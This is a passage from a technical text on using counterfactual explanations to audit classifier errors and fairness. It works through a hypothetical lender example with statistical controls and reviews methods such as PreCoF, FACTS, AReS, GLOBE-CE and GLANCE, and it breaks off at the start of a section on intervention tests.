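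Delaney and colleagues instead asked people to make the counterfactuals. In two studies, participants saw handwritten digits and simple sketches that a model had misclassified, and edited them to explain the mistake. The researchers compared these edits with those of several automatic methods, measuring how far each edited image was from the original, how well it fitted the data, and how closely it resembled typical members of the class. The automatic methods searched for small changes, while people made larger ones that brought the image closer to a typical example.

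The study concerns what people consider a good explanation, not whether they can find a fault in a model, but it suggests how they might go wrong. Shown a badly written 4 that a model classified as a 9, most people would draw a better 4, while the model's nearest counterfactual may only thicken one stroke. A reader who expects a better-shaped digit might describe that change as "a clearer 4" and leave the thicker stroke off the list. The same preference is a reason not to choose a counterfactual method by how natural people find its explanations. An auditor needs to know about the copyright tag, even though people would seldom use it to explain a missed smile.

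In 2022, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations can reveal a spurious feature when the user doesn't know what to look for. They trained models that demonstrably relied on planted features and tested three types of explanation: heatmaps and similar methods that assign importance to parts of the input, scores for named concepts, and lists of the training examples that most influenced a prediction. None reliably revealed the feature when the user didn't know about it, especially if it was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Heatmaps and similar methods also sometimes indicated a spurious feature in models that did not use it.

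The tests did not include counterfactual images, so the result does not apply to them directly. There are reasons to expect them to do better. Bender and colleagues note that a heatmap can't show that a model responds to an object's size, to the colours of the whole picture or to something that is missing, whereas a counterfactual can show the object larger or the colours different. But a reader who isn't looking for blur may well overlook it in a pair of pictures too, particularly if the face has also changed a little.

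A similar experiment could settle this. Researchers would plant a different fault in each of several classifiers, leave others clean, and give readers the counterfactual pairs without saying which classifier they came from. The readers would write down the changes they saw and say whether they suspected a fault. The share of planted faults they listed would show how well this kind of reading finds faults, and the share of clean classifiers they suspected would show how often it gives a false alarm.

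## Counting recurring changes and comparing them with controls

Once every change has a name, the auditor can count how many errors each one corrects. Suppose the hypothetical lender's model wrongly rejected 60 creditworthy applicants in the auditor's data. (All the numbers for this lender are invented.) She sets the employment type to "salaried" on all 60 forms, leaves everything else alone and runs the model again. It now approves 42 of them, so the change's coverage is 70%. She tries the change on every form rather than counting how often her search chose it, because ties between changes would distort that count. If the 60 applicants are a random sample of such errors, the 95% confidence interval for the coverage runs from about 57% to 80%.

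The same change might help rejected applicants in general, so she needs a control. She draws 60 applicants whom the model rightly rejected, since they defaulted on loans that the officers of the time had approved, and makes the same change. The model now approves 18 of them, or 30%. If the true coverage were equal in both groups, the best estimate of it would be 60 out of 120, or 50%, and the test statistic would be

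$$z = \frac{0.70 - 0.30}{\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 \times \left(\frac{1}{60} + \frac{1}{60}\right)}} \approx 4.4$$

The probability of a difference at least this large by chance is about 0.00001.

But the auditor picked this change because it stood out among the 30 she examined. Even if none of the 30 really differed between the groups, there would be a 79% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>30</sup>) that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold, assuming the tests were independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of changes examined, including those she dropped. Here the result is about 0.0004, still well below 0.05. With 60 applicants in each group, a change with coverage of 60% in one group and 40% in the other would pass a single test but fail after the correction, which requires a difference of about 30 percentage points.

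### How common the feature is and how sensitive the model is to it

Changing "self-employed" to "salaried" can only help someone who is self-employed. The change works for 42 of the 45 self-employed applicants who were wrongly rejected (93%) and 18 of the 20 who were rightly rejected (90%). Coverage is prevalence (the share of the group that has the feature) multiplied by sensitivity (the share of those people for whom the change works).

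$$\frac{42}{60} = \frac{45}{60} \times \frac{42}{45} \qquad\qquad \frac{18}{60} = \frac{20}{60} \times \frac{18}{20}$$

Nearly all of the 40-point difference comes from prevalence, and only about 2 points come from the difference in sensitivity. The large z therefore reflects the larger share of self-employed people among the wrong rejections. It doesn't mean that employment counts for more when the model rejects a good applicant than when it rejects a bad one. The model may still be at fault despite the similar sensitivities, because it rejected both groups, and if it relies on employment for everyone, the change will work about equally well in both.

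A raw count can also hide how strongly the model relies on a feature. Suppose 3 of the 60 wrongly rejected applicants gave a foreign address, and changing it to a domestic one gets all 3 approved. The coverage is only 5%, which puts the change near the bottom of the auditor's list, even though it worked every time she could apply it.

Studies that compare groups of people face the same problem. Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023), in *PreCoF*, look for attributes that put a protected group, such as women, at a disadvantage even though the model has no access to the protected attribute itself. For each remaining attribute j they calculate

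$$\mathrm{PreCoF}(j) = \mathrm{CoF}(j, s) - \mathrm{CoF}(j, ns)$$

where CoF(j, s) is the share of the protected group's rejected members who would get a favourable prediction if only attribute j changed, and CoF(j, ns) is the same share for everyone else. They test every attribute with a fixed set of values, so the result doesn't depend on which counterfactual a search finds first.

In one of their datasets, a model predicts whether pupils at two schools, GP and MS, will score above average. Girls had the higher average score (12.25 against 11.41), but the model gave a favourable prediction to 53% of girls and 65% of boys. A move to GP stood out among the changes for rejected girls. Goethals and colleagues explain that more girls went to MS, where scores were lower. This difference in prevalence could make the change stand out even if the model gave the school the same weight for both sexes.

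In *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*, Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023) reduce the effect of prevalence by comparing people who start with the same feature values. They apply their method, FACTS, to a model that uses census data (the Adult dataset) to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Among married people in full-time clerical jobs with a low predicted income, switching to overtime and an executive job changed the prediction for 72% of the men. For the women, no change reached the researchers' 70% threshold.

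Such thresholds can exaggerate a difference. FACTS gave this subgroup an infinite unfairness score, and would have done so even if the best change had worked for 69% of the women. In a narrower subgroup, limited to white employees in the private sector, six more changes reached the threshold for men than for women, and several of these worked for exactly 70% of the men. This put the subgroup first in one ranking. It came 10,063rd in another ranking, which compares the share of each sex that can get a favourable prediction at all, because the shares were almost identical.

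### Why the counts need error rates beside them

The counts so far include only rejected applicants. The lender's data contain 1,000 creditworthy applicants, of whom 200 are self-employed and 800 salaried. The model wrongly rejected 45 of the self-employed applicants (22.5%) and 15 of the salaried ones (1.9%). At the salaried rate, it would have rejected about 4 creditworthy self-employed applicants instead of 45.

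The counterfactual counts could not have shown this. Suppose another lender's model also wrongly rejects 45 self-employed applicants, but out of 2,400 creditworthy ones. That is 1.9%, the same as the salaried rate. An auditor could still find 60 errors there and correct 42 of them with the same change. This might happen if the self-employed applicants had higher incomes that offset the model's penalty for self-employment. The model would still rely on employment, but creditworthy self-employed applicants would be no more likely than salaried ones to be wrongly rejected.

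Error rates alone are not enough either, because they don't show which feature the model uses. Goethals and colleagues give a toy example with ten pupils, in which a model fails anyone who attends School 2 or has a low IQ. It fails four of the five girls and three of the five boys. The pupils' hobbies differ completely by sex, so one established method of adjusting for a third variable attributes the whole difference in failure rates to hobbies, which the model never uses. In a counterfactual test, changing the hobby has no effect, while changing the school would let all four failed girls pass. For the lender, the same kind of test shows that changing self-employed applicants to "salaried" would reduce their wrongful rejections from 45 to 3.

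Kuratomi, Pitoura and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Burden of (Un)fairness Using Counterfactuals*, combine the share of wrong rejections in each group with the distance from those applicants to their counterfactuals. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, use a similar measure, the social burden of group s:

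$$B_s = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta \mid S = s,\, Y = 1,\, f(X) = 0\big] \times \big(1 - \mathrm{TPR}_s\big)$$

Here δ is the cost of the change an applicant would need. The expectation averages it over the group's wrongly rejected members, and TPR<sub>s</sub> is the share of the group's qualified members whom the model approves. Suppose the average cost is 2 units for wrongly rejected applicants in both the self-employed and salaried groups. The groups would appear equally treated if we compared only these costs, but the social burden is 2 × 0.225 = 0.45 for the self-employed and only about 0.04 for the salaried. Barrainkua and colleagues recommend reporting the worst-off group's burden as well as the gap, since a lender could close the gap just by treating the better-off group worse.

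These figures don't show whether employment is a legitimate predictor of repayment. The change would get 18 rightly rejected applicants approved, all of whom defaulted, so a lender that treated everyone as salaried would make more bad loans as well as more good ones. In the school data, both girls and boys scored about two points lower on average at MS than at GP, so the school does help predict scores, although using it puts girls at a disadvantage. Goethals and colleagues leave it to policymakers to decide whether using such an attribute is justified.

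### Choosing a control

The rightly rejected applicants are only one possible control, and each control excludes a different explanation for a recurring change.

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the same class | The change is just as common among all rejections | Whether the model relies on the feature for everyone |
| A model trained without the correlation | The change recurs whatever the model has learned | Other differences between the two models |
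| Random changes | Almost any change would correct these errors | Whether a related feature would do as well |
| Shuffled group labels | The difference between groups arose by chance | Whether it comes from prevalence or sensitivity |

Correct predictions used as controls can share either the errors' predicted class or their true class. The rightly rejected applicants share the predicted class. Creditworthy applicants whom the model approved share the true class, and only 155 of these 940 people (16%) are self-employed, compared with 75% of the wrongly rejected. The auditor can't test whether "salaried" would get these applicants approved, because they already are. But she can switch the salaried ones to "self-employed" to check whether the model relies on employment type beyond the errors.

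For the second control, the lender would train another model on data in which self-employed and salaried people repay equally often, much as Abid and colleagues trained control models without a planted correlation. If changing employment to "salaried" corrected as many errors in that model as in the first, the first model's reliance on employment could not explain the corrections.

Avksientieva (2025), in *REACT*, compares two models of the Adult data in a similar way. For the second, she removed the correlation between the input features and sex. Among people the first model predicted to have a low income, changing working hours alone could switch the prediction to high for 12% of the men and 8% of the whole group. For the second model, the figures were 7.3% and 5.9%, so the men's relative advantage fell from 50% to about 24%. However, Avksientieva also chose the second model's settings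 to balance accuracy against equal rates of favourable predictions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the correlation. The two models also put different people in the low-income class, which may have changed the figures by itself.

As a control, the auditor picks a random column for each self-employed applicant and copies in the value from another applicant. She repeats this a hundred times and averages the coverage. If random changes correct 5% of the errors, the 93% corrected by changing to "salaried" is remarkable. If they correct 60%, most of these applicants lie very close to the decision boundary.

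Distance from the boundary can distort comparisons between groups too. In a model of law students' results, Goethals and colleagues found that nearly every attribute appeared more often in the explanations for rejected white people than in those for rejected non-white people. Only the law school admission test score appeared more often for non-white people. They infer that the rejected white people were closer to the boundary, so a single change was more often enough. An auditor can reduce this problem by comparing people with similar model scores. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, a 2026 paper on credit decisions, matches applicants from different demographic groups on merit before comparing their explanations.

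Shuffling the labels accounts for both chance and the number of changes examined. The auditor pools the 120 rejected applicants, randomly labels 60 of them "wrongly rejected", recalculates the coverage of all 30 changes in both groups and notes the largest difference. She repeats this 10,000 times. The share of shuffles in which the largest difference reaches 40 points estimates the probability that chance alone would produce a difference that large in at least one of the 30 changes. Unlike the Bonferroni correction, this method also allows for overlap between changes, for example when "higher income" and "lower debts" correct many of the same errors. To test sensitivity alone, she would shuffle the labels only among the 65 self-employed applicants, where a difference between 93% and 90% would very often arise by chance.

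### Correlated features and mixed causes

Suppose the loan form also asks for proof of income, and nearly all self-employed applicants send tax returns while salaried ones send payslips. If the model uses both columns and changing either is enough to change the decision, a search for the nearest counterfactual may change employment for 22 applicants and proof of income for the other 20. Each change then looks about half as important as it would alone. If the decision changes only when both columns are changed, changing one at a time has no effect, and the auditor may conclude that the model uses neither. She should change correlated columns both separately and together. If the results can't distinguish two columns, she should report them as one finding.

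Retraining the model without a suspected feature has the same weakness, because other features can take its place. Goethals and colleagues trained three models on each of five datasets: one with all attributes, one without the sensitive attribute, and one without both the sensitive attribute and the attribute with the highest PreCoF value. They measured the percentage-point gap between the groups' rates of favourable predictions.

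| Dataset and protected group | Attribute with highest value | All attributes | Without sensitive attribute | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, women | Marital status | 17.0 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| Young offenders in Catalonia, foreigners | National group | 17.5 | 11.9 | 1.0 |
| Crime, Black communities | Share of children born to parents who never married | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Pupils, girls | School | 4.3 | 11.5 | 6.6 |
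| Law students, non-white people | Admission test score | 15.9 | 14.3 | 7.5 |

The gap almost disappeared for the young offenders but hardly changed for income or crime. In the crime data, the four attributes with the highest values all concern marriage or the presence of both parents, so removing one leaves three with much of the same information. In the income data, the value "husband" in another column still identified married men. An auditor who looked only at the retrained model might wrongly conclude that the model had never relied on marital status.

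An error type can also have several causes. The switch to "salaried" leaves 18 of the lender's 60 errors uncorrected. Of these 18 applicants, 15 are already salaried and 3 are self-employed but need something else. The auditor should count recurring changes again among these 18. Suppose a longer credit history corrects 12 of them but only 2 of the other 42. Its coverage is 23% of all the errors, which would attract little attention, but 67% of the remaining 18. Because this is a second search, its result needs its own control and a further correction for the changes examined.

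A single error can also have two causes. In the toy example, one boy attends School 2 and has a low IQ, and he would still fail if only one of these changed. PreCoF tests one attribute at a time, so it finds no explanation for him. Goethals and colleagues suggest extending it to combinations of attributes. Their experiments included everyone with an unfavourable prediction, but they also propose applying PreCoF only to people whom the model wrongly rejected, as the lender's auditor does here.

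### How hard a decision is to overturn

Other studies measure how much people would have to change to get a different decision. *Bursting the Burden Bubble?* (2022) describes the usual measure, burden, as an approximation of the average distance between a group's rejected members and the decision boundary. Burden can reveal a disadvantage that a count of changes misses. For example, raising income might correct the errors for two groups equally often, but one group might need an extra €2,000 and the other an extra €10,000.

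However, averages can be misleading. Kavouras and colleagues imagine ten employees of two races whom a model has turned down for promotion. The average cost of reaching promotion is 2 for the first race and 2.2 for the second, but the second average is higher because one person has a cost of 6. Four of the five employees of the second race could be promoted at a cost of at most 2, compared with three of the five of the first.

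Avksientieva looks for subgroups that differ most from the overall average. In the Adult data, changing only the level of education would switch the prediction from low to high income for 36% of people predicted to have a low income. The share was 79% for married people and 20% for women classed as "not in family". The model can assign nearly everyone a higher level of education, so prevalence explains little of this difference. Either the married people were closer to the decision boundary or education counted for more in their predictions, but the shares don't show which.

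She also reverses the question for a model that predicts whether Toronto police will strip-search someone they have arrested. She counts how many other places of arrest would have changed the prediction from "no search" to "search". The average was 2.60 places overall, 3.02 for Black men and 4.03 for white people aged 25 to 34. The higher numbers suggest that a "no search" prediction was less secure for these groups. They don't measure how often the model predicted "no search" for them.

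The cost also depends on the method that calculates it. *Fair Recourse for All* cites earlier work in which small perturbations of the data raised the cost for marginalised groups by up to 20 times. An auditor can avoid part of the problem by recording how far a fixed change moves the model's score. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports that, in the Adult data, features associated with sex raised the favoured sex's scores by 7.5 points on average and lowered the other's by 8. The paper argues that the scores are faithful because they agree with the gap in favourable predictions. But averages can agree with a gap even when many individual scores are wrong, and the agreement doesn't show whether the gap consists of errors.

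### Small samples and long searches

In small samples, the true rate is uncertain even when a change corrects every error. If it corrects 50 out of 50, the lowest rate compatible with this result at the 5% level is about 94%, the solution of p<sup>50</sup> = 0.05. For 20 out of 20, it is 86%. The uncertainty is much larger when a change corrects only some of the errors. Among the young offenders in Catalonia, 7 of 28 foreigners (25%) would have received a favourable prediction if they had been recorded as locals, but the 95% interval runs from 13% to 43%. Goethals and colleagues left out a well-known German credit dataset because its test set contained too few rejected people in each group.

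Searching many subgroups makes the problem worse. The rankings from FACTS run past 10,000, and if the auditor tested 10,000 subgroups separately at the 5% level, about 500 would seem unfair by chance. Kavouras and colleagues propose a test that compares two groups' coverage at every level of cost. It treats the model as fair if the largest gap is below

$$\sqrt{-\ln\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{2}\right) \frac{n_0 + n_1}{2\, n_0 n_1}}$$

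where n<sub>0</sub> and n<sub>1</sub> are the sizes of the groups and α is the significance level. For two groups of 75 people and α = 0.05, the limit is 22 percentage points. With a Bonferroni correction for 10,000 subgroups, it rises to 41 points. One of the subgroups that FACTS ranked highest, salespeople aged 41 to 50, had a gap of 32 points between men and women, and its percentages suggest groups of about this size. That gap would count as unfair in a single test but not after the correction. The correction is probably too strict, since many of the subgroups overlap, but the gap needs confirmation on new data.

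All these intervals assume that the cases are independent and come from the population the auditor wants to describe. If one broker filled in 30 of the 50 forms and always left the same box empty, the sample contains much less information than its size suggests. The auditor also can't use 50 errors from the lender's city branches, however consistent, to calculate an interval for people who apply online or live in the countryside.

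## Computing one change that corrects many errors

The lender's auditor tried 30 changes one at a time, which misses combinations. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since 30 changes make 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. A program can instead search for one change, or a few, that will switch the predictions of a whole group. CCE's batch mode searches for changes to concept weights, while other methods search for changes to the columns of a table or the codes of images.

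### Coverage, cost and the number of changes

Let E be a group of inputs and A a set of changes. Applying a change a to an input x gives a new input a(x) at a cost c(a, x), such as the distance between the two. If E<sub>A</sub> is the part of the group that at least one of the changes switches to the target class, then

$$\mathrm{coverage}(A) = \frac{|E_A|}{|E|} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{cost}(A) = \frac{1}{|E_A|} \sum_{x \in E_A} \min_{a} \; c(a, x)$$

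where the minimum covers only the changes that work for x. *GLANCE* (2024), which introduced one of the methods discussed below, uses the name "effectiveness" for coverage, and other papers call it recourse accuracy or validity.

A good result corrects many errors with few, small changes, but these aims conflict. A single fixed change corrects the whole group only if it is large enough for the input furthest from the decision boundary, which makes it larger than necessary for all the others. Giving every input its own change avoids this but doesn't summarise the errors.

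*GLANCE* illustrates the conflict with a simple model of home-equity credit applications from the HELOC dataset. Separate explanations used 1,045 changes and covered everyone at an average cost of 1.16. GLANCE's three changes also covered everyone, at a cost of 1.38. A third method, GLOBE-CE, used 588 changes and covered 99.9% at a cost of 0.41. The separate explanations should have had the lowest cost, since each can use a different change, but the program that generated them does not always find the nearest counterfactual.

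The average cost leaves out inputs whose predictions no change could switch. A method can therefore have a low average cost because it failed on all the difficult inputs, so the average means little without the coverage.

### Rules for subgroups

Kaivalya Rawal and Himabindu Lakkaraju proposed a method called AReS (Actionable Recourse Summaries) in 2020. It produces rules with three parts. A rule for the lender might be "If the applicant is under 30, and if she is self-employed, then change her employment to salaried." The first part describes a subgroup, and the other two give the change.

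To find such rules, AReS divides each continuous column into ranges, such as ages 20 to 29, and lists the combinations of values that occur often in the data. It builds every possible three-part rule from these combinations. It then selects a small set of these rules, typically at most 20, that balances coverage, the difficulty of the changes and the number of failures.

Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2022), in *Global Counterfactual Explanations*, rebuilt AReS and found that it was slow and handled continuous columns poorly. Dividing these columns into wide ranges makes the changes unrealistic, while narrow ranges produce an enormous number of combinations. On German credit data, using only combinations that occurred in at least 22% of cases, they got 119,708 candidate rules. Together these rules could switch 84% of the unfavourable predictions, and evaluating them all took 300 seconds. The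 rules evaluated in the first five seconds already reached 84%, so most of the rest were redundant.

Ley and colleagues shortened the list to the length of its useful part by requiring the combinations to be more common, but coverage fell to 27%. They had more success generating rules differently and discarding most of them early. In five minutes, their version matched results that took the original 45 minutes on the German data and more than 18 hours on HELOC, where all the columns are continuous.

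The frequency requirement is a particular problem for an audit. If the model mistreats applicants with a foreign address and they make up 5% of the data, a threshold of 22% excludes every rule about them. The auditor can lower the threshold, which makes the search slower, or apply it to the errors alone, where foreign addresses may be more common.

*Region-aware Minimal Counterfactual Rules for Model-agnostic Explainable Classification* (Gagliardi, Alfeo and colleagues, 2025) presents RaMiCo, a method that avoids both the ranges and the combinations. RaMiCo pairs an input from one class with an input from another and copies values across, one column at a time. Whenever a copied value switches the prediction, RaMiCo records the column and both values. It then averages all the records for the same column and the same switch. In the paper's example, changes in age from 30 to 35, 32 to 38 and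 28 to 33 become one rule: raising the age from about 30 to about 35 switches the prediction.

To test the rules, Gagliardi and colleagues took each input, retrieved the records from the most similar cases, and applied the resulting changes together. The changes produced the predicted switch for 74% of inputs on average across five datasets and two kinds of model, compared with 70% and 61% for two other ways of extracting rules. On data about telephone customers, RaMiCo's rate was only 45% to 50%.

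Averaging can also produce a rule that works for nobody. Suppose a model approves only people aged between 30 and 50. One applicant gets approved when her age is changed from 20 to 35, and another when his is changed from 60 to 45. The average of these records is a change from 40 to 40. Gagliardi and colleagues report the spread of the values with each rule and recommend splitting a rule whose spread is too large.

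The rules also depend on how the pairs are chosen. On the Adult income data, 73% of the rules from randomly chosen pairs did not appear among the rules from pairs close to the decision boundary. RaMiCo therefore combines several ways of choosing pairs, but it changes only one column at a time when it looks for rules.

### One direction with a separate step for each input

Ley and colleagues went on to propose GLOBE-CE in 2023. It looks for a direction that the whole group shares, but lets each input move a different distance along it:

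$$x' = x + k \cdot d$$

The direction d is the same for everyone, and k is the smallest step that switches the prediction for the particular input x.

Suppose d stands for €2,000 more income and €1,000 less debt. Three rejected applicants get approval at k = 0.5, k = 1.2 and k = 3, so the third needs €6,000 more income and €3,000 less debt. If k is limited to 1.5, coverage is two out of three, and the average step for those two is 0.85. If the limit is 3, all three get approval and the average rises to about 1.57. A fixed change would need k = 3 for every applicant to cover all three.

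To find the direction d, GLOBE-CE draws many random directions, moves the whole group the same distance along each, and keeps the one that switches the most predictions. It then tries many step lengths, such as 1,000, along that direction and records the shortest one that switches each input's prediction. If too many inputs still haven't switched, it adds the direction that switches the most additional inputs.

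Categories need extra treatment, because nobody can be 0.4 salaried. GLOBE-CE represents employment as one number per category, with 1 for the applicant's own category and 0 for the others. After adding k·d, it chooses the category with the largest number. Suppose d adds 1.0 for "salaried", 0.6 for "temporary" and 0.2 for "self-employed". A self-employed applicant then has k for "salaried" and 1 + 0.2k for "self-employed", so she becomes salaried once k exceeds 1.25. A temporary worker becomes salaried once k exceeds 2.5. In general, category i changes to the category m with the largest entry in d when

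$$k > \frac{1}{d_m - d_i}$$

A single direction therefore amounts to a list of rules that take effect one after another as k grows. On German credit data, the first three rules all changed the status of the applicant's account to the same category, and together they switched 81% of the unfavourable predictions. Adding one rule about the telephone and another about employment raised that share to 94%, at an average cost of 1.12. An auditor could learn a lot from such a list because it shows how much each rule adds.

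Ley and colleagues compared GLOBE-CE with AReS and a faster version of it on four datasets, using three kinds of model. A cost of 1 meant changing one category or moving a continuous column by a tenth of its range. The table gives coverage for the neural networks, with the average cost in brackets.

| Dataset | AReS | Fast AReS | GLOBE-CE, one direction | GLOBE-CE, three directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
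| Criminal reoffending | 51% (2.3) | 64% (1.5) | 66% (1.5) | 70% (1.5) |
| German credit | 73% (1.6) | 72% (1.4) | 85% (1.2) | 90% (1.1) |
| Credit card default | 7% (1.0) | 99.8% (4.2) | 98.5% (1.3) | 100% (1.1) |
| HELOC | 5% (1.0) | 52% (5.5) | 93% (4.3) | 95% (3.8) |

The low costs for AReS in the last two rows are based on only the few inputs it switched. GLOBE-CE with one direction took 2 to 7 seconds, while AReS took from about 100 seconds to nearly three hours.

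The random search makes GLOBE-CE's results somewhat unstable. With a different kind of model on the German data, one direction covered 95% of the inputs but three covered only 83%. Adding a direction cannot undo earlier switches, so the two runs must have started from different directions. An auditor should repeat the search several times before interpreting the direction it returns.

### A few changes for different groups

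In *GLANCE* (2026), Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues also want to keep the number of changes small, and they let the user set it. The 2024 version of the paper counts every step length in GLOBE-CE as a separate change, so it reports 588 changes for the HELOC data. This makes sense for advice, since an applicant needs to know how much more she has to earn. An auditor may need only the direction of the change, and if only directions are counted, GLOBE-CE's answer is shorter than GLANCE's.

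GLANCE divides the group into many small clusters of similar inputs and generates counterfactuals for each. It then repeatedly merges the two clusters that are most alike, considering both the inputs and the changes they need, until the chosen number of clusters is left. Two clusters of applicants with similar incomes can therefore stay separate for longer if one needs less debt and the other a different form of employment. GLANCE then keeps the most effective change from each remaining cluster.

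The result depends heavily on the method that supplies the candidate changes. *GLANCE* tested four such methods in an experiment with eight changes on the Adult data. Coverage was between 99.6% and 99.9% for all four, but the average cost ranged from 1.8 to 9.4.

Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Perspectives*, do the grouping and the search in a single step. Each input i belongs to a group g(i), and the method adjusts the groups, the directions and the step lengths together:

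$$x'_i = x_i + k_i \, d_{g(i)}$$

The method also penalises counterfactuals in regions where real data are rare. Another penalty discourages large numbers of groups, and its weight partly determines how many groups the method finds. So if a search on misclassified inputs returns four groups, the model may not have four faults.

In their comparison, splitting the inputs into groups helped on three of the six datasets. On images of handwritten digits, GLANCE switched 30% of the predictions with all the inputs in one group and 100% with four groups. The figure also rose from 57% to 84% on data about wines, and from 68% to 84% on an artificial dataset. On the other three datasets, GLANCE already switched at least 97% with a single group, and using more groups lowered the figure slightly.

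*CEL*, the benchmark from July 2026, also tested methods of this kind. AReS switched only 17% of the predictions on the Adult data. *CEL* attributes such failures to searching for one rule for the whole population, and reports that GLANCE achieves high coverage by using groups. But the benchmark's other results suggest that the main problem was the fixed size of the change. GLOBE-CE with a single direction and GLANCE with a single group both succeeded in all or nearly all cases, while T-CREx, which uses groups, had very low success rates.

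These rankings may not hold in other tests. In the earlier comparison by Furman and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *CEL*, T-CREx switched between 79% and 100% of the predictions, while GLOBE-CE switched none on the digits. If a search finds no shared change, the auditor can't conclude that none exists until she has tried another method.

High coverage may also hide implausible counterfactuals. *CEL* points out that a change that suits the centre of a group can push inputs at its edge into regions with few real cases. For example, subtracting €5,000 of debt may be reasonable for most of the group but gives a negative debt for someone who owes €3,000. Checking plausibility for each input, and not only on average, would catch this.

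### Directions for images

Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, apply the same idea to images. Their image generator uses a short code for each image, typically 512 numbers. They alter one photograph's code in many random ways and run the classifier on the resulting pictures. They then train a small network on these trials to predict how a change in the code affects the classifier's score and the picture's appearance. The network's gradient gives a direction in which to change the code. For every other photograph, they search along this same direction for the step that best combines a switched prediction with a small visible difference.

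A single direction switched the predictions of smile and age classifiers on 96% to 97.5% of celebrity portraits. For chest X-rays, the share ranged from 75% for lung lesions to 91% for lung opacity. The method doesn't need access to the classifier's internals, so an outside auditor could use it.

But the same direction can produce different visible changes in different images. When Sobieski and Biecek moved portraits along one direction for age, the skin and mouth changed in a woman's face, while in two men's faces the change was mainly around the upper lip. They suggest that the classifier may associate moustaches with older men. An audit needs a recurring change that people can name, and a direction that alters the skin in one portrait and the upper lip in another doesn't provide one. The auditor still needs readers to describe what changed in each pair of pictures.

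The direction is not unique either. When Sobieski and Biecek repeated the search from five different photographs, all five directions switched about 96% of the predictions but affected the eyes and chin differently. The method can also produce further directions at right angles to each other, and for smiles the best three of these switched 91%, 78% and 73% of the predictions. A direction that switches the prediction for nearly all the portraits is therefore less remarkable than it sounds, because many others may do almost as well.

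### What people learn from a shared change

Two experiments give some idea of whether shared changes help people understand a model. The idea for *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (Warren, Keane and colleagues, 2023) came from dairy farmers who were trying out a system that predicts disease in cows. The farmers often saw the same prediction for several similar animals and said they would learn more about patterns in the herd from a shared explanation.

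Warren and colleagues' method takes five similar cases with the same prediction, generates a counterfactual for each, and finds the columns that change most often. It then tries values for these columns from real cases in the other class and keeps the values that switch the most predictions in the group.

They tested such explanations on 207 people, using the Adult data. Participants first read descriptions of 40 people and guessed each person's income class. After each guess they learned whether it was right and saw an explanation of the model's prediction. One set of participants saw separate counterfactuals, for example that Tom would have earned over $50,000 if he had worked 50 hours a week instead of 43, and that Mary would have needed 62 hours instead of 40. A second set saw shared ones, in which the figure was 50 hours for both Tom and Mary. A third set saw the shared explanations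 with a hint that the person belonged to a related group. All participants then guessed the income class of 40 new people without feedback or explanations.

Warren and colleagues report that shared counterfactuals led to "modest but definite improvements" in people's understanding of the system. This is encouraging, since participants saw the explanations one at a time and had to notice the pattern across them. But they were learning to predict outcomes, which people can do well without recognising that the model's rule is faulty. Nobody asked them whether the model was wrong to use working hours.

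Ley and colleagues ran a small experiment that comes closer to an audit. They asked machine learning practitioners whether a model treated two groups differently, and analysed 16 responses. One model had stricter rules for women, but most rejected women needed only a change with a cost of 1, while most rejected men needed one with a cost of 2. Getting approved was therefore harder on average for the rejected men. Of the eight participants who saw explanations from AReS, seven said the suggested changes were biased, but none described the bias correctly. Of the eight who saw GLOBE-CE's, seven described it correctly. Ley and colleagues attribute the difference to GLOBE-CE showing how many people each rule applies to. Without those numbers, participants could see the stricter rule for women but not how few women it affected.

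### From advice to an audit of errors

Most of these methods are meant to advise people whom a model has turned down, so they search for changes that help anyone with an unfavourable prediction. An auditor who uses them unaltered may learn very little about errors. Suppose the lender's model rejected 600 people, 540 of them correctly. A change that turns all 540 correct rejections into approvals, but none of the 60 errors, has a coverage of 90%. The auditor therefore has to restrict the search to the errors.

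As in the search for single counterfactuals, she also has to drop any settings meant for realistic advice. For instance, Furman and colleagues allowed the number of well-managed accounts in the HELOC data to rise but not fall. Cost functions that represent a person's effort have a similar effect because they heavily penalize changes to age or nationality.

Even with the right group and settings, high coverage is weak evidence of a systematic fault unless the change is small. Adding €200,000 to every applicant's income would correct nearly all the lender's errors, but it would probably also get most of the defaulters approved. The auditor should limit the size of the change and plot how coverage grows as she raises the limit, with one curve for wrongly rejected applicants and another for rightly rejected ones. If the curves are almost the same, the change helps rejected applicants in general.

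A gap between the curves can still mislead, because the wrongly rejected applicants may simply be closer to approval. To check this, she can run the search a second time on the rightly rejected applicants and then try each group's best direction on the other group. Ley and colleagues mention such an exchange as a way to compare groups. They also recommend using the same random directions in both searches, so that luck in the draw doesn't create a difference. With the same cost limit throughout, the lender's results might look like this:

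| Direction from the search on | Wrongly rejected, switched | Rightly rejected, switched |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejected (change to "salaried") | 70% | 30% |
| Rightly rejected (lower debts) | 35% | 50% |

In this example, lowering debts worked less well for the wrongly rejected applicants than for the other group. It should also have worked better for them if they were merely closer to approval, so the two groups seem to need different changes. Part of that difference may again come from the larger number of self-employed people among the wrongly rejected.

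As with any change picked from many candidates, the percentages in such a table should come from applicants whom neither search used.

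## Testing a suspected pattern on new data

The lender's auditor now suspects that the model rejects creditworthy applicants because they are self-employed. She can't confirm this with the errors that led her to suspect it, because she chose the switch to "salaried" from 30 changes based on how well it corrected those errors.

She can use the errors she set aside at the start to estimate how much of that success was luck. If the switch corrects 70% of the errors in the first half and 62% in the second, the pattern is real but slightly weaker than it looked. However, both halves come from the same records, so anything odd about those records will affect both. They also contain only errors, so they can't show how the model treats applicants it judged correctly. She therefore needs an intervention test, in which she edits the suspected feature in applications that played no part in the search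 and measures the effect on the model's output.

### A prediction that could turn out wrong

The test has four steps:

1. State the feature as a condition that a program can check.
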